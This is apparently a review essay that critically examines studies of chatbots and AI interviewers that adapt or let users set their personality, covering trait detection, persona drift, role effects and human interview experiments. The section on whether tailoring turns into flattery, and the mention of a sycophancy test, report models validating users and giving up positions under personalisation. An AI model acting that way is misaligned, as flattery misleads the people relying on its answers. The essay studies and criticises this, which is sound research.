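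It is less clear that the chatbot should match the user's other four traits. A disorganised person may need structured guidance more than an organised person does. *Vibe Check* (Rahman and Desai, 2025) also reviews research with mixed results. In some experiments people preferred computer characters similar to themselves, in one they preferred a character with the opposite personality, and a study of a health assistant found no significant benefit from matching. The chatbot's developers call their table a design choice and don't claim to have validated it.

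### Twenty simulated sessions

To test the chatbot, the developers had GPT-4 play ten users. Five were open, organised, outgoing, agreeable and calm, and the other five were the opposite on every trait. Each simulated user had one session with the adaptive chatbot and one with an ordinary supportive chatbot. The 20 sessions had six exchanges each, giving 120 replies, half from each chatbot.

GPT-4 Turbo judged the detected personality correct overall on 59 of the adaptive chatbot's 60 turns. For individual traits, the detectors were right only 83.3 percent of the time, ranging from 65 percent for conscientiousness to 100 percent for neuroticism. The overall figure overstates their accuracy, because they missed conscientiousness on 21 turns, so at least 20 of the 59 personalities marked correct lacked a trait. Most of the errors were fairly harmless, because the detector gave a 0 and the program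 left out an instruction. Only 2 of the 300 trait labels were in the wrong direction.

The judge also decided whether each reply met the needs of the user's personality. The ordinary chatbot's replies did so on 5 of 60 turns (8.3 percent), and the adaptive chatbot's on all 60.

This difference is so large partly because the judge applied the design's own criteria. It was given each user's personality and checked whether the replies were adapted to it, but only one of the chatbots had instructions to adapt. The result shows that GPT-4 followed its instructions and that a related model could detect this, but not that anyone would feel better supported.

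The developers had other models score the replies again. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't told which chatbot had written each reply, still favoured the adaptive one. But it rated only 16 of the adaptive chatbot's 60 replies as meeting the user's needs, 29 as uncertain and 15 as not meeting them. These scores may be too low, because the task was harder without information about the users' personalities. Even so, the 100 percent figure depends on the judge. No independent human raters scored the replies.

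The simulated users' traits were also unusually easy to infer. A model told to be anxious will usually write in an obviously anxious way, and few real people are at the same extreme on all five traits. When the developers tried six mixed personalities, accuracy for individual traits fell to 58.1 percent. Real people's traits are probably even harder to infer, given the weak correlations Zhu and colleagues found in real interviews.

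In the test with mixed personalities, both chatbots answered identical user messages, so the comparison is fairer than in the first test, where the messages differed. Three model judges still preferred the adaptive chatbot, by 0.79 to 1.39 points on a scale from 0 to 2. The developers conclude that adapting can help even when the detectors miss some traits. That may be true, but a benefit that persists despite so many missed traits may not come from matching the user. Any specific instruction about tone might make a reply seem more personal. The developers could check this by giving the chatbot another user's personality or, as they plan to, by shuffling the table of instructions.

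### Giving people the controls

If people set the model's personality themselves, nobody has to guess their traits. Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Fixed to Flexible* with 60 people recruited online. Each person talked to a GPT-4.1 chatbot about three imaginary problems, in random order. The researchers classed coping with a deadline as informational support, making sense of a nightmare about a giant talking sandwich as emotional support, and leading a difficult team as appraisal support, meaning help with evaluating a situation.

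Next to the conversation were eight sliders, each with five positions. They came from an earlier study of the personality that GPT-3 expresses, and not from the Big Five:

- decency (politeness and kindness)
- profoundness (emotional and intellectual depth)
- instability (how much its mood swings)
- vibrancy (energy and flair)
- engagement (how chatty and curious it is)
- neuroticism (self-doubt)
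- serviceability (how actively it helps)
- subservience (how readily it obeys and agrees)

People set all eight sliders before each conversation and could move one after each of the six exchanges. The program put the current settings into the prompt, along with a description of every slider position. At the lowest setting for decency, for instance, the chatbot could insult the user.

The researchers grouped people by their final settings and, separately, by how they had moved the sliders.

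| Task | Sliders averaging 3.5 or more in the largest final group | Size of that group | Most common pattern of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Serviceability, decency, engagement, vibrancy, profoundness | 46.7% | Experimenting, often raising traits (63.3%) |
| Nightmare | Serviceability, profoundness, engagement, decency | 58.3% | Moving sliders up and down in reaction to replies (63.3%) |
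| Leading a team | Serviceability, decency | 58.3% | Keeping settings steady (48.3%) |

People wanted a helpful and polite chatbot in every task, and more depth when talking about a nightmare than when planning how to lead a team. But in the deadline task, a second large group (38.3 percent) wanted a chatbot that was high only in serviceability, so knowing the task would not have been enough to choose the right personality for everyone.

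The patterns of adjustment are harder to interpret. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues give contradictory accounts of the deadline task. They report in their results that 63.3 percent of people experimented, but write in their discussion that most kept their settings steady. They also acknowledge that some people may have moved the sliders out of curiosity.

The chatbot's prompt may also have affected the settings. The model was instructed to build up its answer gradually and save the complete solution for the last of the six exchanges, and one participant complained about the wait for an answer. Someone who raised serviceability halfway through may have wanted a more helpful personality in general, or may have been tired of waiting.

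Before the study, people rated their trust in AI systems in general at 3.57 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated their trust in this chatbot at 3.85. Jayasiriwardene and colleagues attribute the higher rating to the chatbot's competence and its human-like warmth, which people had shaped with the sliders. But the ratings measure trust in different things, and someone can distrust AI in general and still trust a chatbot that has just been useful three times. The study also had no group with a fixed personality, so it can't show whether the sliders increased trust.

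The evidence on autonomy has the same gap. People rated the experience positively and many enjoyed being in charge, but a quarter of them reported that the sliders had little effect. Others wanted to move several sliders at once or start from ready-made personalities, and one found it hard to predict the combined effect of all eight. A few also found the chatbot rude or unpleasant, even though they controlled its decency. People often have to see a mistake before they can use the controls to correct it.

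### The Fluid Personality Framework

A developer could also combine the two approaches, as in the Fluid Personality Framework that Rahman and Desai (2026) propose in *Behavior-Adaptive Conversational Agents*. Before every reply, the program would take into account the task, its urgency, and the user's goals, traits and history. One part of the program would then choose a role, such as coach, tutor or library, and another would choose whether to express each trait at a low, medium or high level.

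For example, an agent helping someone to exercise more might be a planner while they set goals, a cheerleader when they make progress and a tutor when they ask how muscles recover. It would give an urgent medical reminder briefly and seriously, without small talk. Separating role from intensity is sensible, because even a good coach can be exhausting if every message is enthusiastic. But the proposal doesn't specify how to turn urgency or a user's traits into a setting, and Rahman and Desai have not built or tested it.

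They support it with their earlier experiment, *Vibe Check*, which they summarise as showing that medium expression beat both extremes on trust, intelligence and enjoyment. In that experiment, 150 people each planned a trip with one of three chatbots, which expressed all five traits at a low, medium or high level throughout. The medium chatbot scored significantly better than the low one on all six measures, but significantly better than the high one on only two, perceived intelligence and likeability. The evidence that medium beats high on trust and enjoyment is therefore weak.

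The word "expression" is also a little misleading here, because a chatbot low in agreeableness and conscientiousness has an unfriendly and disorganised personality rather than a faint one. It is not surprising that people planning a holiday disliked it. The comparison between medium and high expression is more useful for a developer who wants to know how much warmth is too much.

Even if medium is best, if anything that is a reason to keep the level at medium throughout a conversation rather than change it. The framework needs evidence that the best level differs between tasks, which an experiment with one task can't provide.

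Rahman and Desai also measured how close each person's traits were to the chatbot's, by combining the differences on all five traits into one distance. People with a closer match gave better ratings, which would support the framework's idea of making an agent less extraverted for introverts. However, most people score near the middle on personality questionnaires, so the medium chatbot was probably the closest match for many of them. That makes it hard to tell whether they liked it for being similar to them or for being moderate.

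The evidence for changing roles is better. Rahman and Desai cite research on a voice assistant that acted as a genie for commands, a *Star Trek* computer for information and a search engine when something went wrong. People enjoyed it more than an assistant with a single role and were more willing to adopt it, but they trusted it about as much and thought it about as intelligent. However, the assistant changed its role to suit the type of request, rather than changing the intensity of its traits to suit the person.

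### Whether tailoring turns into flattery

All these designs may lead a model to tell people what they want to hear. The slider study is slightly reassuring. Its users could have chosen a chatbot that always agreed with them, but subservience averaged below 3.5 in the largest final group for every task. When the model infers the user's traits instead, the user doesn't make that choice, and the model may become more agreeable without anyone asking for it.

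*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tests how information about the user changes a model's behavior. It distinguishes two behaviors that are often both called sycophancy. Affective alignment is about tone, such as validating the user's feelings, which a model can do while still telling the user they are wrong. Epistemic alignment is about content, such as adopting the user's beliefs or giving up a position under pressure.

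Nine models answered the same questions with and without a description of an invented user, which included details such as age, job, education and Big Five traits. The models had no instructions on how to use the description. GPT-4o mini then compared the two replies. The table shows how often it rated the personalised reply higher on each measure, averaged over the models, so 50 percent means no difference.

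| Setting | More validation of feelings | More hedging | Closer to the user on content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal advice | 65.8% | 70.0% | 26.8% (accepts the user's framing) |
| Moral judgement | 63.8% | 68.3% | 50.9% (accepts the user's framing) |
| Debate | Not measured | Not measured | 70.4% (is open to the user's view) |

Personalisation softened the model's tone in both settings where tone was measured separately. Its effect on content varied. When people asked for advice, personalised replies were more likely to challenge how they had described the problem. For example, if someone asks how to stop a sister from ruining every holiday, a reply can question whether the sister is the one ruining them. Personalisation made no consistent difference to moral judgements. In debates, where the model had already argued for a position, personalisation made it more open to the user's view.

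Adding irrelevant, neutral text to the prompt made no difference in a check with one model, Qwen3 235B, so the extra openness did not come from the prompt's length. When the user disagreed with the model, demographic details alone had nearly as large an effect as a full description (83.5 versus 84.5 percent), so a developer can't avoid the problem just by leaving out personality traits. An interviewer that knows only a respondent's age and job might be affected too.

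Kelley and Riedl attribute the differences to the model's role. They argue that an adviser uses personal information to diagnose the problem, while a peer uses it to keep the relationship pleasant. This is plausible, but they didn't ask the same model the same question in both roles. The advice questions and debates also differed in subject, format and what the judge measured, and any of these could explain the results. Their classification is also questionable in one case, because they count a set of scenarios about long-term goals as a peer setting although they designed it to test advice.

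The result for advice may also be less encouraging than it looks. Kelley and Riedl chose the user descriptions at random, so the traits were unrelated to the person who wrote the question. A model that challenged someone's account of a family quarrel because the description mentioned high neuroticism would count as independent, even though it had relied on irrelevant information. A chatbot that infers a real user's traits wrongly could make the same mistake.

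In longer simulated debates, one copy of Qwen3 235B defended a position for ten rounds while another attacked it. The defender gave way more often as the rounds went on. Knowing about its opponent made no significant difference, but the defender gave way more often when the opponent also argued from invented personal experience. Some of this may be reasonable, because personal experience can include relevant facts. If a user says the night bus no longer stops near her house, for example, a model may change its answer because of that fact rather than to flatter her.

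Kelley and Riedl also point out that real users may not notice the difference between tone and content. This matters for interviewing even when the model takes no position. If a respondent complains about the bus and the interviewer replies "That sounds exhausting", the interviewer has only acknowledged a feeling, but the respondent may think it agrees that the service is bad.

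## Testing whether a changing personality is still consistent

The systems described so far change a model's manner on purpose, so a test of consistency can't simply reward a model for staying the same. Suppose two interviewers each speak to two upset commuters and two hurried ones, and raters score the warmth of every reply from 0 to 10. The first interviewer scores 8 and 7 with the upset commuters and 3 and 2 with the hurried ones. The second scores 8 and 3 with the upset commuters and 7 and 2 with the hurried ones. Their scores have the same average and variance, but the first interviewer treated similar people alike, while the second seems to have been warm or cool at random.

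Low variance therefore can't define consistency in an adaptive model. It is more useful to ask three separate questions:

- Does the model show the intended state? If the program called for high warmth, raters who don't know the setting should find the reply warm.
- Does it respond alike in like situations? Two respondents with similar troubles should get similar warmth, even if they describe those troubles in different words.
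- Do its role and facts stay fixed? "Ana from the transport authority" should keep her employer and purpose, and give the same definition of a late bus, whether she is warm or brisk.

A model could pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it could be warm whenever the program requires warmth and still tell one respondent that it works for the bus company. Benchmarks such as PERSONA-EVOLVE and SPBench address only the first question, because they score each reply separately.

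The second question has a basis in psychology. *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior* (2026) describes a theory in which personality is a set of stable if–then patterns. For instance, a woman may go quiet whenever someone criticises her work and argue whenever someone criticises her friends.

### The same prompt in four settings

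Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave language-model agents identical personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. Each prompt set one Big Five trait high or low, and the other party was always an agent with no personality prompt, so no humans took part. The settings were:

- ice-breaking, in which the agent answered three casual questions
- negotiation, in which it was a buyer demanding a refund from a seller who wanted a bad review removed
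- a group decision, in which two agents with opposite rankings of five artworks had to agree on which to save from a museum fire
- empathy, in which it replied to someone in distress, such as a person who had failed an exam again.

The researchers counted types of words, ran a personality classifier on the agents' utterances, and used a model as a judge to rate each trait from 1 to 5. The judge's ratings differed most between high and low prompts in ice-breaking and the group decision, and less in negotiation and empathy.

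The word counts hardly changed between settings. Agents with the high-agreeableness prompt scored 10.3 or 10.4 for positive emotion words in all four settings, and those with the low prompt scored 4.6 or 4.7. Surprisingly, an angry dispute over a refund contained about as many positive words as small talk. The evidence that the setting changed how traits came across therefore comes mainly from the classifier and the judge. The judge was given the setting, so it may have applied a different standard in each one.

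Han, Kwon and Gratch recorded what the agents did as well. The table shows how often the two sides reached an agreement.

| Prompted trait | Negotiation: high | Negotiation: low | Group decision: high | Group decision: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0% | 0% | 90% | 50% |
| Conscientiousness | 10% | 0% | 50% | 60% |
| Extraversion | 10% | 20% | 80% | 40% |
| Agreeableness | 20% | 0% | 90% | 70% |
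| Neuroticism | 0% | 10% | 90% | 30% |

Every rate is a multiple of 10 percent, so each may come from only ten dialogues. If so, the 20 percent for agreeable buyers represents two agreements. The size of the concessions is more informative. By the end of the negotiation, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 percent of the refund, while disagreeable buyers had mostly given up less than 10 percent. In the group decision, agreeable and open agents moved about halfway to their partner's ranking, more than twice as far as agents with the opposite prompts.

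### Adaptation or loss of control

Han, Kwon and Gratch use Whole Trait Theory to interpret these differences as "coherent adjustments" to each setting. An agreeable person also becomes less accommodating in a dispute, so a model that imitates one well should too.

A less favorable explanation is that the prompt stops controlling the model's behavior. A refund dispute contains strong cues about how a buyer behaves, and the model may follow those cues instead of the sentence about its personality. The high and low prompts would then produce more similar agents in negotiation, as the judge found.

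The agreeableness prompt still had a large effect on how much the buyer conceded, which is evidence against a complete loss of control. But this evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent without a personality prompt always played the other party, so the experiment doesn't show how a buyer without one would have behaved.

A better experiment would add that buyer and repeat each dispute in different words. The table gives invented agreeableness scores, from 1 to 5, for four possible agents.

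| Agent | Small talk | Dispute | Same dispute, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personality prompt | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Agreeable prompt, adapts | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Agreeable prompt, loses control | 4.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Agreeable prompt, erratic | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 |

The adaptive agent is less agreeable in a dispute than in small talk, but still more agreeable than the unprompted agent. It behaves the same way when the dispute returns. If the prompt has lost control, the adaptive agent is indistinguishable from the unprompted one.

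An adaptive agent might also have an if–then pattern of its own. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) measure such patterns by subtracting each persona's average and each setting's average and looking at what remains. In the neuroticism row of the agreement table, for example, anxious agents reached agreement in 0 percent of negotiations and 90 percent of group decisions, an average of 45. Calm agents reached it in 10 and 30 percent, an average of 20. The settings average 5 and 60, and the overall average is 32.5. Based on these averages alone, anxious agents should agree in 45 + 5 − 32.5 = 17.5 percent of negotiations and 45 + 60 − 32.5 = 72.5 percent of group decisions. They actually agreed 17.5 points less often than that in negotiations and 17.5 points more often in group decisions. If the same pattern appeared in a new set of dialogues, loss of control would be a poor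 explanation for it. But each percentage comes from perhaps ten dialogues, so the pattern could easily be luck.

In Harry and Feng's test, personas were too rigid. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 1,667 Reddit users in different forums and gave ratings as each of them. With fixed personas, differences between people accounted for 91 percent of the variation, or 80 percent when the prompt also mentioned the forum. In the users' real posts, they accounted for about 1 percent.

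That 1 percent is a doubtful target. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026), the source of the posts, used GPT-4o to score them from two different sets of extracted features. The two scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06, so much of the apparent variation within a person may be measurement error. Still, 91 percent is also far above the 18 to 33 percent that Bauditz and colleagues cite for people's Big Five states. Apparently, a persona can be too rigid when the model fills in ratings, even though it can be too weak when the model has to argue about a refund.

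### Switching personality partway through a conversation

All of these agents kept the same instructions throughout a conversation. In *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the instructions change, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that can read images. They prompted it to be high or low on one trait, held one round of dialogue, then told it to be the opposite. For eight of the ten switches, the table compares its questionnaire scores, from 1 to 5, with those of a model that had the target trait from the start.

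| Target trait | No prompt | Target from the start | Target after the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low openness | 4.00 | 1.00 | 2.30 |
| High extraversion | 3.38 | 5.00 | 3.88 |
| Low conscientiousness | 3.33 | 1.22 | 1.56 |
| Low agreeableness | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| High neuroticism | 2.88 | 4.50 | 4.38 |
| Low extraversion | 3.38 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Low neuroticism | 2.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| High conscientiousness | 3.33 | 4.56 | 4.89 |

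The new trait appeared in all eight cases, but in five it was weaker than without a switch. The difference was large for high extraversion, where the prompt raised the score by 0.5 points instead of 1.6, and for low openness. Of the other three scores, two were the same as without a switch and one was more extreme.

Jia and colleagues attribute the weaker scores to residual effects of the first personality. But they added the second prompt to the conversation without removing the first, so a simpler explanation may be that the model had two contradictory instructions. A program like Herr Schneider's replaces the old instruction, so only the old replies remain. Researchers could test how much those replies matter by deleting the first prompt before the switch. They could also start with a neutral round to check whether any earlier dialogue weakens a new trait.

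The model then described images and answered questions about them. The table averages the results over all ten trait settings.

| Test | No prompt | One personality | After a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions (word overlap with human ones) | 22.7 | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| HallusionBench (resisting visual illusions and false details) | 40.6 | 26.5 | 30.1 |
| MMStar (general visual reasoning) | 61.1 | 58.5 | 53.4 |
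| MMMU (general visual reasoning) | 21.3 | 22.9 | 19.4 |

Personality prompts made the descriptions more like human ones, even when the personality was switched. On HallusionBench, any personality lowered accuracy, but the largest drops were smaller after a switch. High extraversion alone reduced the score from 40.6 to 14.1, but the score was 29.9 after a switch from low to high extraversion.

Jia and colleagues conclude that the two personalities balance each other, which fits the results on HallusionBench but not those on MMStar. On MMStar, all ten settings did worse after a switch than when the model had the same trait from the start. For four of the five traits, both switched versions scored below both unswitched ones, so a blend of the two personalities can't explain the loss. Contradictory instructions may have distracted the model. For an interviewer, this is a reason to test accuracy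 before and after each change of personality.

### When a role hides a trait

An interviewer's role can also change how a trait comes across. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. Its prompt specified a high level of one Big Five trait or no trait, and an emotional style, a rational style or no style. They generated 20 dialogues in English and 20 in Japanese for each of the 54 combinations of role, trait and style, with another agent playing the other party. Gemini 2.5 Flash then rated the traits.

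The table shows roughly what share of the variation in each English rating came from the trait prompt, the role and the style.

| Rated trait | Trait prompt | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

A neuroticism prompt worked almost regardless of the role or style. For agreeableness, the instruction to be emotional or rational mattered more than three times as much as the instruction to be agreeable. This may partly be a ceiling effect, because chatbots are usually agreeable without any prompt and the study included no prompts for low agreeableness.

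In the salesperson role, the overall personality profiles were similar whichever trait the prompt specified, except neuroticism. The prompts seem to have lost some control in this role, which might explain the refund dispute, but comparisons with an unprompted agent in each role show that control didn't disappear for every trait. When the style was left open, the extraversion prompt raised extraversion by about the same amount in each role, while the effects of the openness and conscientiousness prompts depended on the role. Whether a prompt stays effective across roles therefore seems to depend on the trait.

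The results also suggest that a developer who wants a kinder interviewer should try changing its style before its traits. In casual chat with no trait specified, however, the emotional style made the agent seem less conscientious and less emotionally stable as well as more agreeable. A respondent might like such an interviewer but trust it less to record the answers properly.

All of these results depend on ratings by a model, Gemini, and no people rated the dialogues. Ratings from a second model, o3-mini, correlated with Gemini's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. Nagao and colleagues rightly treat the ratings as estimates of how the agent comes across.

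### Why questionnaires are weak evidence

Jia and colleagues used only a questionnaire to measure the model's personality after the switch. A model can answer "I am talkative" with "strongly agree" because its prompt says it is talkative, and still write short replies.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared the questionnaire answers of 12 chat models with their behaviour on psychological tasks. These included a card game that measures risk-taking, a test of social stereotypes and questions about how confident the models were in their own answers. Another task tested sycophancy by having a model answer a moral dilemma, then showing it the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction that studies of people would predict,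 compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

The researchers then prompted the models to be agreeable. Self-reported agreeableness rose sharply, but in most versions of the test the models were about as likely as before to adopt the user's opinion. A prompt for self-control raised self-reported self-control but did not reliably change risk-taking.

This is good evidence against using a questionnaire to predict what a model will do. It is weaker evidence that personality prompts are superficial, because being kind doesn't require changing one's mind about a moral dilemma. The largest models also did somewhat better. Qwen3 235B's links ran in the expected direction 82 percent of the time, the only result clearly above chance. The study left out models that reason at length before they answer.

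Questionnaire scores can also change for reasons largely unrelated to a model's manner. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a questionnaire that scored each trait on a 60-point scale, after telling them, for instance, that they were at a restaurant or had lost their job. In the locations where GPT-4o mini's conscientiousness score dropped, it typically fell by about 2 points. When the same model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building agents, the score fell by nearly 20 points in several locations. The prompt told the models to take the situation into account, so some of the change came from following that instruction. But the results differed so much between two ways of running the same model that a single score can establish little.

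A fairer test of an interviewer would combine blind human ratings of its replies with counts of actions such as interrupting a topic or accepting a vague answer.

### How personas fade in long conversations

Even a persona that works at the start may not last. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play eight fictional characters, including a vampire and the computer HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of dialogue. The user asked about the character's life in one type of dialogue and wanted practical help, such as a recipe or a travel plan, in the other. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point, so they could compare a model's early answers with much later ones.

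In both types of dialogue, the models kept to their characters less as the conversation went on. Their style became less like the character's, they showed less of the character's background knowledge, and they mentioned being a language model more often. Their Big Five scores moved away from the character's and towards those of the same model with no persona. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona from no persona had fallen by 41 percent. The effect was smaller in larger models, but it appeared even in the largest.

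Practical tasks made the fading worse, which is a problem for interviewers because they have a task to complete. However, few surveys last 100 rounds, and the models received the persona only at the start. A system that writes a new instruction before every reply may fade less. The users' messages were also fixed in advance, so they couldn't depend on the model's replies. A model judge did most of the scoring, and it agreed fairly well with one of the researchers on 250 ratings.

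One likely cause is that the original instruction becomes a shrinking share of the text the model processes. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) gives this explanation in its review of earlier work. One study it reviews found significant drift by the eighth round, well within the length of an ordinary interview.

Models sometimes drift away from their default manner rather than towards it. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' activations over simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, starting from their usual helpful-assistant character. The models stayed close to this character in conversations about coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A model may therefore drift in a different direction in an interview about grief or debt than in one about bus times.

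Newer models also drift. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models in long coding sessions. Some drifted almost immediately, others after dozens of steps, and one hardly at all. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens restored some of the usual assistant manner in every model. That suggests reminders work, though a custom persona may be harder to restore than a default one.

Fading is especially hard to notice in an adaptive interviewer because it can look like adaptation. If an interviewer starts brisk and is gentle by the fortieth question, it may have responded to an upset respondent, or its instructions may have lost their effect. A researcher could check by repeating an early situation, such as a hurried one-word answer, and seeing whether the brisk manner returns.

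The interviewer's role needs a separate check. *SPASM* (2026) asks a simulated character the same questions before and during a conversation, turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates

drift = 1 − cosine similarity between the new answer and the first one

An answer with the same meaning gives a drift near 0. The questions cover the character's concerns, emotions and motivation. An adaptive interviewer's answers about emotion should be free to change, so a developer would apply the measure only to questions with fixed answers, such as who runs the survey, what it is for and what counts as a late bus.

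## Interviewers given different personalities

Changing an interviewer's manner, even consistently, is of little use unless manner affects what people say. The closest evidence comes from comparisons in which real people talked to interviewers with different personalities. Each interviewer kept one personality throughout, so the comparisons test the effect of having a trait rather than of changing it.

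### Kaya and Albert

In an early comparison, *Confiding in and Listening to Virtual Agents* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) tested two text-based interviewers in a real hiring round, at a firm that had 800 applicants for one position. Half the applicants were invited to talk to Kaya, a warm, cheerful woman, and the other half to Albert, a reserved, assertive man. Of these, 157 finished an interview with Kaya and 159 with Albert. They spent well over an hour and wrote about 1,600 words on average.

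The system predates large language models. It looked for patterns in what an applicant typed and replied with sentences that people had written in advance, including the follow-up questions. Neither interviewer could invent its own follow-up questions, so differences in the applicants' behaviour can't come from one inventing better questions than the other.

The researchers wrote each personality into the wording in four ways.

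| | Kaya | Albert |
|---|---|---|
| Asking | Appeals to feelings and acts familiar | Appeals to reason and keeps a polite distance |
| Persuading | Empathy, comfort, agreement | Reassurance, commitment, forgiveness |
| Small talk | Chats about herself | Hardly any |
| Style | Questions, suggestions, exclamation marks, emoticons | Statements, demands, very short replies |

For example, Kaya mentioned that her role model was Margaret Hamilton before asking an applicant about theirs. Albert was more likely to acknowledge an answer with "Understood."

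Applicants noticed at least some of the difference between Kaya's and Albert's personalities. They rated Kaya highest for being calm, cheerful and warm, and Albert highest for being calm, rational and assertive. Li and colleagues report only the top three ratings for each interviewer, so we can't tell how much warmer Kaya seemed. Applicants found her more like a friend (2.74 against 2.39 out of 5), but the two did not differ significantly in how likable, helpful or enjoyable applicants found them.

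### How the researchers measured confiding and listening

Li and colleagues predicted that applicants would confide more in Kaya and listen more to Albert. One of their two measures of confiding was a 20-item questionnaire on impression management, the tendency to make oneself look better than one is. It includes statements such as "I sometimes tell lies if I have to", and a higher score means more impression management.

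The other was a set of three choices about what to share with the hiring manager. One concerned the applicant's biggest weakness. For example, if she said it was impatience, Albert might reply that, judging from her writing, it was disorganisation, and ask whether she agreed. She could then send the manager her own answer, Albert's suggestion or nothing. The remaining two choices were about her opinions on controversial subjects. The interviewer questioned each opinion, asked how confident she was in it and let her decide whether to share it.

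Seven measures tracked whether applicants listened to the interviewer. Two recorded whether they clicked on an article it recommended. In the other five, the interviewer suggested a description of the applicant, such as her top strength, and tried to persuade her to send that to the manager instead of her own.

Applicants who talked to Albert scored 0.46 points higher on the index of sharing choices, contrary to the prediction, and 0.39 points higher on the listening index. The test statistics imply that each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so a randomly chosen applicant from Albert's group would outscore one from the other group about 57 percent of the time. Both effects are small, and neither would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the three outcomes the researchers tested.

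On the questionnaire, applicants averaged 12.68 with Albert and 12.93 with Kaya, a gap of 0.07 standard deviations, and the interviewer was not a significant factor. Li and colleagues nevertheless cite this result when they conclude that people were more honest with Albert. The only significant factor was trust, and applicants who placed more trust in their interviewer flattered themselves more. The researchers suggest that people want to impress those they trust, such as their parents.

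I am not convinced that the sharing choices measure confiding at all.

 

An applicant scores highest on the first choice if she disagrees with the interviewer's account of her weakness but sends it to the manager anyway, which looks more like giving in than opening up. On the opinion questions, sharing counts for more when the applicant's confidence is low, so an interviewer that made people doubt their opinions could raise the score without persuading anyone to share more. An applicant who admitted a weakness to Kaya but kept it from the manager would count as unwilling to confide in Kaya, although she had just done so. Albert's results could therefore all reflect people going along more often with an assertive interviewer.

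### Whether the applicant's personality mattered

The program also estimated each applicant's traits from the text of the interview. Li and colleagues reduced 35 estimated traits to seven factors and looked for links with the applicants' behaviour, separately for each interviewer:

- More anxious and vulnerable applicants were less willing to confide in Kaya (a coefficient of −0.26).
- More agreeable applicants were more willing to listen to Kaya (0.28).
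- More extraverted and more neurotic applicants flattered themselves less with Albert (−0.59 and −0.63).
- Conscientious applicants trusted both interviewers more (0.15 for Kaya and 0.17 for Albert), and open-minded ones also trusted Kaya more (0.25).

If the first result is right, an interviewer should perhaps become less bubbly when it detects anxiety. The emotional-support chatbot based on the Zurich Model does roughly the opposite by giving anxious users extra comfort.

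But the evidence is weak. The researchers found seven significant links out of 56 possible ones (seven factors, four outcomes and two interviewers), and chance alone would produce about three at the usual threshold. They also didn't test whether any link differed between the interviewers, so although anxiety was significant only with Kaya, its true effect could be similar with Albert. The program's trait estimates may be inaccurate too, because models' estimates only weakly matched people's questionnaires in the interviews that Zhu and colleagues studied. And since the estimates came from the same conversations, Kaya's chattiness could have changed how applicants wrote and therefore which traits the program detected.

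### Personality or gender

Kaya was a woman and Albert a man, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the interviewer's personality from the effect of the interviewer's gender. Li and colleagues controlled for the applicant's gender, but this doesn't solve the problem, because the results may depend on whether the applicant and the interviewer are the same gender.

The interviewer's gender apparently mattered. *The Effects of Virtual Agents' Characteristics on User Impressions and Language Use* (2018), which also covers 316 applicants and two interviewers of different genders, reports that people tended to find an interviewer of their own gender more trustworthy and one of the other gender more extraverted and personable. About 81 percent of the applicants who met Kaya and Albert were men, so Albert might have seemed trustworthy, and Kaya friendly, even if the two had used identical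 words. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed to test a warm Albert and an assertive Kaya too.

The setting probably matters too. *Trusting Virtual Agents* (2019), which covers four deployments with 1,280 users, again found an advantage for the assertive interviewer in a high-stakes job interview, but also that the context of the interview influenced whether people confided in the interviewer and listened to it. A job applicant has more reason to cooperate with a stern interviewer than a commuter answering questions about buses does.

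There is also evidence against giving an interviewer a reserved personality. *From robots to chatbots*, a review, describes a study in which people disclosed less to a counselling chatbot when it had a visual cue, especially if its personality was introverted. Albert had both a portrait and a reserved personality.

### Which interviewer got the longest answers

A newer test used conversational AI and a low-stakes topic. Virtual Incentives, which sells rewards for research participants, ran it with Outset, which sells an AI interviewer. According to Virtual Incentives' *How AI Surveys with Personality Boost Participant Responses*, 250 people in four groups answered the same 12 questions about where they choose to live. One group had a neutral interviewer, and the others had an empathetic, authoritative or humorous one. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

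| Interviewer | Average words | Average minutes | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1,012 | 15 | 67 |
| Empathetic | 1,226 | 19 | 65 |
| Authoritative | 1,321 | 22 | 60 |
| Humorous | 1,553 | 22 | 71 |

Virtual Incentives describes these results as increases in "engagement" of 21, 31 and 53 percent, but the percentages are increases in word count. Word count doesn't measure the truth or depth of an answer, and a long answer can reveal less than a short one.

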